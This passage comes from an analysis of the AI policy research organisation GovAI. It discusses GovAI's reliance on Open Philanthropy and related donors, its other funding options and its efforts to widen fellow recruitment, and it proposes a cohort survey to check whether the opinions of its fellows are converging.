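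Other donors have paid for a substantial part of GovAI's growth, but Open Philanthropy has probably still provided more than half of its money. Some of the other donors belong to the same network. Longview's AI Program Director is a GovAI affiliate, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, is on Weiss-Blatt's short list of major funders. With these donors, GovAI could better survive losing a grant, which was its stated reason for seeking more donors, but they are less likely than donors outside the network to challenge its assumptions.

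GovAI's other funding options also have drawbacks. It refuses money from companies, for good reason. Money from the British government would strengthen Cruz's case and make it awkward to criticise British policy. The most useful new donor would probably be a foundation that cares about AI but doubts that catastrophic risks should be the top priority. GovAI has not reported a large grant from such a foundation.

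GovAI has done more to widen recruitment. Applications have risen steeply, more come from people who are mid-career or later, and the Washington programmes reach people who would never have moved to Oxford. GovAI also planned to choose Research Scholars with a wider range of skills and to try a Senior Visiting Fellowship for established professionals in 2025. But a larger applicant pool does not guarantee a wider range of opinion among those accepted. Candidates must still show a serious interest in GovAI's mission, and recommendations from its network still help it find Research Scholars.

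An anonymous survey could show how much this matters. GovAI could ask each cohort about open-weight models, export controls, licensing and a pause on the first and last days of the fellowship. If fellows arrived with similar answers, GovAI would need to change its selection. If they arrived with different answers and left with similar ones, it would need to look at its teaching, and perhaps bring in supervisors who disagree with it.
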